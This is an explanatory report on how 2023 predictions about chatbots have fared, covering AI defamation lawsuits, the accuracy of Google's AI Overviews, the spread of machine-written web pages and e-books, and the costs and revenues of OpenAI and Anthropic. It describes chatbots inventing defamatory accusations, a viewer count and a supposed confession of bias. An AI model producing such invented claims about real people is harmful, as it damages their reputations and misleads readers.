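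Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, in what Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes as apparently the first suit over a chatbot's defamatory statements. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains that ChatGPT carried warnings about inaccuracy and that the journalist admitted he hadn't believed the output. Walters, a radio host, was also a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) reported that he could not.

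That ruling gives companies less protection than it seems to, because much of it depends on the reader being sceptical. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says its customers believed what they read. In a suit filed against Google in March 2025, it alleges that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI showed them a false statement that the state attorney general had sued the company. No government body had ever sued it. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* counts the case among at least six AI defamation suits in the United States over two years.

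The activist Robby Starbuck first sued Meta over its chatbot's claim that he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They settled in August 2025, so no court ruled on the case. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused on 24 July to dismiss his suit against Google. Starbuck lists 22 false statements from August to October 2025, including accusations of child rape and of abusing an ex-wife who does not exist. He says he had been warning Google since December 2023, which matters for actual malice because a company that has received a complaint can less easily claim ignorance.

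The decision was modest, because Delaware courts ask at this stage only whether a claim could conceivably succeed, and Adams took Starbuck's allegations as true. Some of those allegations are odd. Google's chatbot produced his figure for how many people saw the statements, 2,843,917, and also the claim that Google had deliberately biased it against him. Google replied that Starbuck could hardly call the chatbot a habitual liar and then rely on its confession. Language models don't normally have access to other users' conversations, so the chatbot probably invented the number, as it did the ex-wife. Adams still declined to rule out the bias claim so early (Claims Journal, 2026).

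None of this settles the question about Section 230. Cason ruled for OpenAI on other grounds. Google challenged only Starbuck's evidence of damages, publication and malice, and assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory.

On 28 May 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for AI-written search summaries that tied two publishers to scams, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. The system had confused the publishers with other companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court therefore treated the summary as Google's own content, according to Moody (2026) in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*. It also rejected the defence that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly, an argument close to the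 one that helped OpenAI in Georgia. Google said it would appeal, Richard Connor of Deutsche Welle reported.

### How often search answers are wrong

Volokh had predicted that chatbots would be "the new search engine". In May 2024, Google made AI Overviews, its AI-written summaries, the default for many US searches, and users quickly found absurd ones. *Google's AI summaries cause headaches and spawn memes* (Axios, 2024) lists dangerous advice about rattlesnake bites, the false claim that Barack Obama is Muslim and a suggestion to use glue to keep cheese on pizza. The glue suggestion seems to have come from a Reddit post. As with Bing and Turley's op-ed, the page existed, but the system misread what kind of page it was. Google (2024) admitted to "odd and erroneous overviews" but complained that many of the screenshots were fake.

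Oremus's colleague Shira Ovide wrote the Post's article on the glue. It included Simon Willison's advice for using language models, "distrust and verify" (Willison, 2024, *25th May 2024*).

That is still reasonable advice. An analysis by the start-up Oumi, published by The New York Times in April 2026, found that Google's AI Overviews were accurate about 90% of the time (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026). Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. If every search produced a summary, a 10% error rate would mean 57 million wrong answers an hour. Many searches don't produce one, so the true number is lower, but it could easily be in the tens of millions.

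Readers often can't fully confirm an answer by checking its links. The linked pages did not fully support more than half of the correct answers, the Miami Herald reported, so fewer than 45% of all answers were both right and properly sourced. In one case, Google showed a user a summary stating that there were no credible reports of the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about the mystery surrounding his death.

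The 10% rate applies to one product on one set of questions, and no single hallucination rate describes all the leading models. A chatbot that answers from memory about an obscure person is likely to do worse, while one that searches carefully and reads what it finds should do better.

### The book with the same title

A month after the Turley article, Oremus reported on people selling machine-written text. Chris Cowell, a software developer in Portland, Oregon, had spent over a year writing a manual, *Automating DevOps with GitLab CI/CD Pipelines*. Three weeks before its release, another book with the same title appeared on Amazon under the name Marie Karpos. Cowell could find no trace of her online. The Washington Post's *He wrote a book on a rare subject* (2023) reports that the second book's publisher, a Mumbai firm called inKstall, had listed dozens of similar books, each by a different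 author and with five-star reviews from the same few people.

The evidence that AI had written the book was circumstantial. For instance, the book's code samples looked like screenshots of ChatGPT. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 590* suggests that someone may have copied the title from Amazon's pre-order page. Amazon removed the book after the Post asked about it, but did not give a reason.

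Oremus used the case to introduce a wider trend. In a survey by the marketing firm Semrush, 370 of the 894 customers who replied (41%) said they used AI to help produce most or all of their new content. Semrush's customers publish in order to rank in search results, so they are not typical writers. Eugene Levin, a Semrush executive, said that a decent review of five grills used to cost $250 and now cost $10. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had found 49 sites that seemed to be mostly or entirely AI-written. It found them partly by searching for phrases such as "As an AI language model", a method that misses sites whose publishers delete those phrases.

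Oremus himself predicted from this that human authorship of online material was "on track to become the exception rather than the norm". He did not say when this would happen, or whether he meant everything online or only new material.

### Has human writing become the exception?

Estimates of how much text is written with AI depend on what one counts. For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026), Pew Research Center ran a detection program on almost half a million English-language pages from a large web archive. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) describes a smaller study of 65,000 web addresses by the firm Graphite. For *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), Reimers and Waldfogel studied the ten million e-books released on Amazon from 2020 to 2025 and ran a detector on the first 1,000 words of about 48,000 of them.

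| Text examined | Period | Share with signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
| English-language web pages of any age (Pew Research Center) | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pages published since ChatGPT's release (Pew Research Center) | July 2026 | 35% |
| New web articles in Graphite's sample (Axios) | Since November 2024 | about half |
| New Amazon e-books (Reimers and Waldfogel) | 2025 | over half, passing 60% during the year |

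The forecast has come true for new Amazon e-books but not for the web as a whole. Among new articles in Graphite's sample, AI and human writing are about even. The forecast has been much more accurate than one that Axios attributes to Europol, the EU's police agency. That one, from 2022, predicted that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026. In January 2026, Pew found signs of AI text on 9.4% of .com pages but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

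Detectors make mistakes, and *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) warns that their accuracy varies sharply with how someone produced the text. Two checks suggest that these figures are roughly right. Pew's program flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so false alarms can explain only a small part of the rise. Reimers and Waldfogel checked their detector against the growth in monthly releases, which rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. If AI accounts for all the growth, its share of late-2025 releases is about 67%, close to what the detector found.

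Kashmir Hill of The New York Times reported on this study after finding an AI-generated biography of herself on Amazon, as FlowingData's *Generated book slop* (2026) recounts. Amazon told her that it had not seen such growth in its own figures, but it would not share them. The professors had expected romance to be the most affected genre but found that nonfiction was. In computers and technology, Cowell's category, the busiest month of 2025 had 4.5 times as many releases as the busiest month of 2022.

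NewsGuard's count has risen from 49 sites to 3,006, according to *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, last updated in March 2026). Some of that increase must come from better methods, since NewsGuard now uses a detection program and has analysts review the results. The company still reports 300 to 500 new sites a month.

### What people read

Oremus had noticed that a lot of this output might not matter much. Cheap articles compete for the same few places in search results, so publishers make ever more of them. Many of the sites, he wrote, are "never seen by human eyes". Josh Jaffe, whose company Ingenio used to publish one celebrity astrology profile a month and could now publish 10,000, told him that publishing such pages isn't a viable business.

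In Reimers and Waldfogel's sample, books with detected AI text had an average of 5.9 reader ratings, compared with 81.9 for other books. This overstates the difference, because the AI books are newer and have had less time to collect ratings. After the researchers adjusted for age and category, the gap was 61%. It also shrank between 2023 and 2025. Most of the gap reflects who uses AI, since just over a third of the raw gap remained when the researchers compared books by the same author.

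Sales of fiction containing AI text are catching up faster. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) matched the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and other genre fiction on Amazon with daily sales. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of titles and 12.1% of sales overall, but their share of sales had reached roughly 20% by the second quarter of 2026. The best-selling of these books sold 80,431 copies. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text. Since 2023, Amazon has required authors to tell it about AI-generated work but not to tell customers, according to a 2024 Post article that the Press Herald reprinted.

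Some readers evidently like machine-written books. In one week in late 2025, 13 history books appeared under the name Blake Whiting, and reviewers praised one as an excellent overview. In *Who Is Blake Whiting?*, published in The American Scholar, the journalist Andrew Lawler concludes that no such person exists. The books appear to rehash Lawler's own work, among others'. The archaeologist Eric Cline called the one based on his research "a complete rip off", but conceded that it "reads beautifully and is accurate".

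Cline's complaint differs from the one Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, made in Oremus's article. Mitchell feared that readers would lose track of what was true as invented claims spread. A study of the web up to mid-2025 found no statistically significant evidence that more AI text had lowered factual accuracy, according to infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2026). That finding is somewhat reassuring about the web on average, but not about cases like Turley's or Starbuck's.

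Cowell worried less about lost sales than about whether people would keep writing niche technical books. The evidence is mixed. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue per book fell between 2023 and 2025 in seven of eight fiction genres, even for books with no AI text. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors who published before ChatGPT have released more books since 2023. Both can be true if authors are working harder for less money. But the second finding covers eight categories, which include romantic fantasy, world history and sports biography but no computing manuals.

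## What chatbots cost to run and who would pay (June 2023)

A month after his article on machine-written books, Oremus argued in The Washington Post's *AI chatbots lose money every time you use them* (5 June 2023) that computing costs made companies lose money on every chat. He argued that this hurt users too, because it led companies to keep their best models from the public and rush to make money from chatbots that might not be ready. Tom Goldstein, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told him that the models in use were "really not the best models available".

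Oremus gave the fullest account of his own views a week later, in an interview for Marketplace's *Costs of AI spur quest for a cheaper chatbot* (2023). He said the "AI revolution" was "heavily subsidized" by companies competing for market share, and that the effort they were putting into making chatbots cheaper could have gone into making them more accurate. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had refused to discuss costs with him, so he relied on outside analysts and one public remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

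### Training and running a model

A company pays to train a model once, then pays for the computing to run it, called the inference cost, each time someone uses it. As a rough rule, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of training text, and running the model takes two per parameter for every token it processes or generates. Running the model has therefore taken more computation than training it once users have put more than three times as many tokens through it as were used in training.

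Oremus told Marketplace that running costs dwarf training costs in the long run. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. Once a model like that has processed about 900 billion tokens for users, running it has taken as much computing as training it. If 100 million people each had one 1,000-token conversation with it a day, they would reach that total in nine days.

He was right about a single model, but OpenAI keeps training new ones. In 2025 it spent $19.2 billion on research and development and $7.5 billion on "cost of revenue", which includes running models for customers. The figures come from audited accounts that Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the industry, obtained and reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). Microsoft alone charged OpenAI $10.6 billion for research computing, which Zitron takes to be mostly training,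 and $6 billion under cost of revenue.

Both kinds of work need graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fill 350 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's leading chips in 2023 held 80 gigabytes, so one copy of the model needed at least five of them. Nvidia designed nearly all such chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made them. Altman told Congress that he would love people to use ChatGPT less, because "we don't have enough GPUs."

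### A bill for 100 million users

Altman said in late 2022 that a conversation with ChatGPT cost single-digit cents, and ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users by February 2023. Oremus loosely multiplied the two and concluded that it came to "real money". The total depends on how often people chatted, which neither figure measures, so the usage rates below are assumptions.

| Assumed use by each of 100 million people | Monthly bill at 1 cent | Monthly bill at 9 cents |
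|---|---|---|
| One conversation a month | $1 million | $9 million |
| One conversation a day | $30 million | $270 million |

PC Gamer's *OpenAI may have lost more than half a billion dollars* quoted an outside estimate of running costs of $700,000 to $1 million a day, or $21 million to $30 million a month. That is close to the cost of the cheapest daily-use scenario. The chip newsletter SemiAnalysis put the cost of one GPT-3.5 prompt at $0.0036, so three prompts would cost about a cent.

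These numbers fit the article's headline less well for paying users. A free chat with no advertising always loses money, but a $20 monthly subscription covers 222 conversations at nine cents each, or 2,000 at one cent. Subscribers also had access to GPT-4, which cost more to run, and Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, said that serving a large model typically cost much more than customers paid. His remark appears in *The High Cost of Serving LLMs*, a 2023 summary of the Post's reporting published by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

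The same summary includes an estimate that answering every Google search with GPT-3.5 would cut the company's annual operating income from $55.5 billion to $19.5 billion. The estimate assumed 320,000 searches a second, or about ten trillion a year. At five trillion a year, the cost would still be $18 billion. Google had said that it built Bard on a relatively small version of LaMDA to save on processing, which is the best direct evidence for Oremus's claim that cost was limiting the quality of chatbots.

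### Cheaper text and larger bills

Oremus said a lot would depend on whether companies could make models smaller "without sacrificing too much quality", which they later did. According to Stanford's AI Index for 2025, the price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5 on a standard exam-style test fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Better chips and small models trained for longer on better text contributed to the drop.

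Total spending still rose because people used far more tokens, often from newer, more expensive models. For example, a 2022 chat that used 1,000 tokens at $20 per million would have cost two cents. A programming job that takes an AI agent five million tokens at $2 per million would cost $10, which is 500 times as much even though the price per token is a tenth of what it was. Models that write out their reasoning before answering also use many more tokens per question.

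The same arithmetic applies to revenue. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* thought the company's revenue could grow despite falling prices if usage grew faster than prices fell. According to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), OpenAI managed this in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue rose almost 50% from the previous quarter after aggressive price cuts, among other things.

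Oremus's forecast that quality would improve more slowly in the short term has not held up. He assumed that making chatbots cheaper would take engineers away from making them better, but a method that gets more ability out of each unit of computing can do both. Customers also pay for quality. Lorica (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO* that models Anthropic had released in the six months before September 2026 brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue. A company that neglected its next model to save money on the current one would soon lose most of its sales. Cost was also not the main obstacle to accuracy, since Bing was already running on GPT-4 when it repeated the false accusation against Turley.

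### Ads, prices and the free version

Oremus thought companies would have to raise prices, switch to cheaper models or put ads in their free products. Altman had said he didn't want ads in ChatGPT, but at a Senate hearing he had declined to rule them out.

Ads arrived in ChatGPT in February 2026, for users of the free version and of Go, a low-priced plan. Battelle (2026), in *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, called the sponsored links at the bottom of the chat "harmless enough" for now but expected them to become far more sophisticated. OpenAI said at the time that it matched ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads. By August, Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, was describing a narrower system that ignored past chats. OpenAI labels the ads and keeps its other paid plans free of them, according to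 Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India* (2026).

Most of the analysts Oremus interviewed doubted that advertising would be enough, and so far they are right. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), dated 31 August, reported that ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week. That is less than a dollar per user per year, which at Altman's 2022 figure would have paid for between 11 and 100 conversations. The $1 billion is also only about 2% of OpenAI's total revenue, which had reached an annual rate of roughly $50 billion by the end of September. However, the ad business was under 200 days old, and Google's and Facebook's also began small.

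Prices rose mostly through new plans. ChatGPT's standard subscription has stayed at $20 a month, which Altman chose without a proper pricing study, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune. OpenAI added a $200 plan in December 2024, and a month later Altman said it was losing money too, because subscribers used it so much. He was considering charging by use, as Anthropic now mostly does. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, which leaves the company exposed to falling token prices.

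"We're not going to get their best product for free," Oremus told Marketplace. His sources had said that the free ChatGPT would never be as good as the models sold to businesses. OpenAI gave free users GPT-4o, then its main model, in May 2024, and GPT-5 on the day of its release in August 2025. Free users could send only a limited number of messages to either model before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller one, and OpenAI reserved the settings that reason longest for subscribers. Free users can also turn off ads if they accept fewer messages. TechRadar's *ChatGPT will let you ditch ads for free* tested this option. Oremus's sources were right that the free version would stay behind, but the gap is now more about how much computing free users get than which model they get.

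### Whether inference still loses money

The accounts Zitron obtained are the best source on OpenAI's costs. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) has the same totals for revenue and operating loss.

| OpenAI, billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Revenue left after that cost | 1.05 (28%) | 5.57 (43%) |
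| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

On these figures, OpenAI makes money from running its models but loses money on research. Critics reply that the 43% margin leaves out the cost of many free users. When Epoch AI revised its estimates in March 2026, it had to take the computing for free users out of sales and marketing, which suggests that OpenAI books at least some of it there. If all $5.73 billion of sales and marketing spending had gone on free users' chats, serving everyone would have cost $13.23 billion, slightly more than OpenAI's revenue. That assumption is extreme, because the $5.73 billion also has to cover advertising and sales staff. Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing, billed only $527 million of it. Counting just that sum as free chats would lower the margin to 39%. OpenAI had other suppliers,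 so the true margin is probably between these two estimates.

Anthropic's figures are harder for the critics to explain. In the second quarter of 2026, it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Lorica points out that this spending includes training, so running models for customers must have cost less than half of revenue. Revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72 in the third quarter, mainly because Anthropic bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, according to the research firm Sacra. Chips are evidently still scarce. Even so, about 42% of revenue was left after all computing costs. Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners such as Amazon in full, and the partners' share must come out of that 42%.

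"Every time you use them" no longer fairly describes paid use at either company, though an average can hide customers who cost more than they pay, as Altman found with the $200 plan. According to Epoch AI, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, say that each model even earns back its development cost, and that the company loses money only because the next one costs so much more. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and brings in $2 billion after running costs the following year. If the company spends $5 billion on its successor that same year, it reports a $3 billion loss. Such a company will be in serious trouble the first time a successor doesn't sell well enough.

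### Who can afford to build them

Oremus expected few companies to build leading models, because investors would ask how a start-up could afford to lose as much money as the tech giants for as long. He expected most start-ups to adapt the giants' models instead.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank with funding from Microsoft and Amazon, disagreed the next day. He told one of Oremus's colleagues that he saw no bottleneck in talent, funding or computing because new products kept arriving, according to ITIF's *AI’s Steep Costs Are Already Triggering Competition Concerns* (2023). But a start-up can launch a product on somebody else's model, so a stream of new products is what one would expect if Oremus was right.

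By late 2026 Oremus looks right about the number of companies but partly wrong about which ones. Anthropic was a two-year-old start-up when it refused to discuss costs with him. In the third quarter of 2026 it reported revenue of $17 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, although the two companies count partner sales differently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft helped it get there, as their marketplaces accounted for 48% of its revenue in the first half of the year. It has also signed $630 billion of computing contracts, and Tully calculates that it can't cancel 70% of them.

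OpenAI's losses have kept growing in dollars but have shrunk relative to its revenue. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, while its loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. Including stock compensation, it lost about $13.5 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. Anthropic's equivalent loss was $567 million, after about $2 billion of charges for matching donations. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 even if revenue triples to $105 billion. The subsidy Oremus described is much larger than in 2023, and most of it now pays to develop the next model.

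### Cheap copies

Oremus saw a "silver lining" in open-source models. He said a developer could train one on GPT-4's outputs and get something "maybe halfway as good or two-thirds as good" for much less money. Stanford researchers had already tried a version of this in March 2023, spending under $600 to train a small Meta model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. In May, Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found that models trained this way picked up ChatGPT's confident style but little of its knowledge. People rated their answers highly, but the models showed almost no improvement on tests of factual accuracy.

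The estimate now looks too low, though nobody has a scale for measuring whether one model is two-thirds as good as another. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that scored about as well on math tests as OpenAI's o1, which had been fully released less than two months earlier. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months. It adds that open-weight models narrow that lead but don't replace the software and support that tie large customers to Anthropic.

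Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, has since become the subject of a diplomatic dispute. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing it on an "industrial" scale. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended it in talks as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

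The second account fits better with Gudibande and colleagues' finding that imitation alone did little for a weak model. A strong model can learn more from a rival's outputs, particularly if they include written-out reasoning, but its developer has to build it first. Either way, distillation makes Oremus's question about who would pay harder for the American companies to answer. A developer that gets part of its research from a rival's outputs can set its prices just above the cost of running its model, while Anthropic and OpenAI need to charge enough to fund their next one.

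### What investors made of it

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5%. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), linked the fall to worries about financing and returns on AI spending, and to the midterm elections, which might slow the construction of data centres. Only some of these concerns are about whether chatbots are profitable. About two weeks later Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in a record share sale that valued it at $1.5 trillion. By early December its valuation had slipped to $1.4 trillion. OpenAI, meanwhile, was struggling to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. According to Dina, a backer of both firms complained to the Financial Times that this put their valuations far too close together.

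Character.AI, the chatbot company founded by Noam Shazeer, did worse. Its users spent hours talking to its characters, mostly for free, which made it a nearly pure example of the business Oremus had worried about. Shazeer went back to Google in 2024, and the company began relying more on other developers' models. It declared bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The cost of running models doesn't fully explain the bankruptcy, because Character.AI also faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform at auction and will keep the chatbots running if the court approves the sale.
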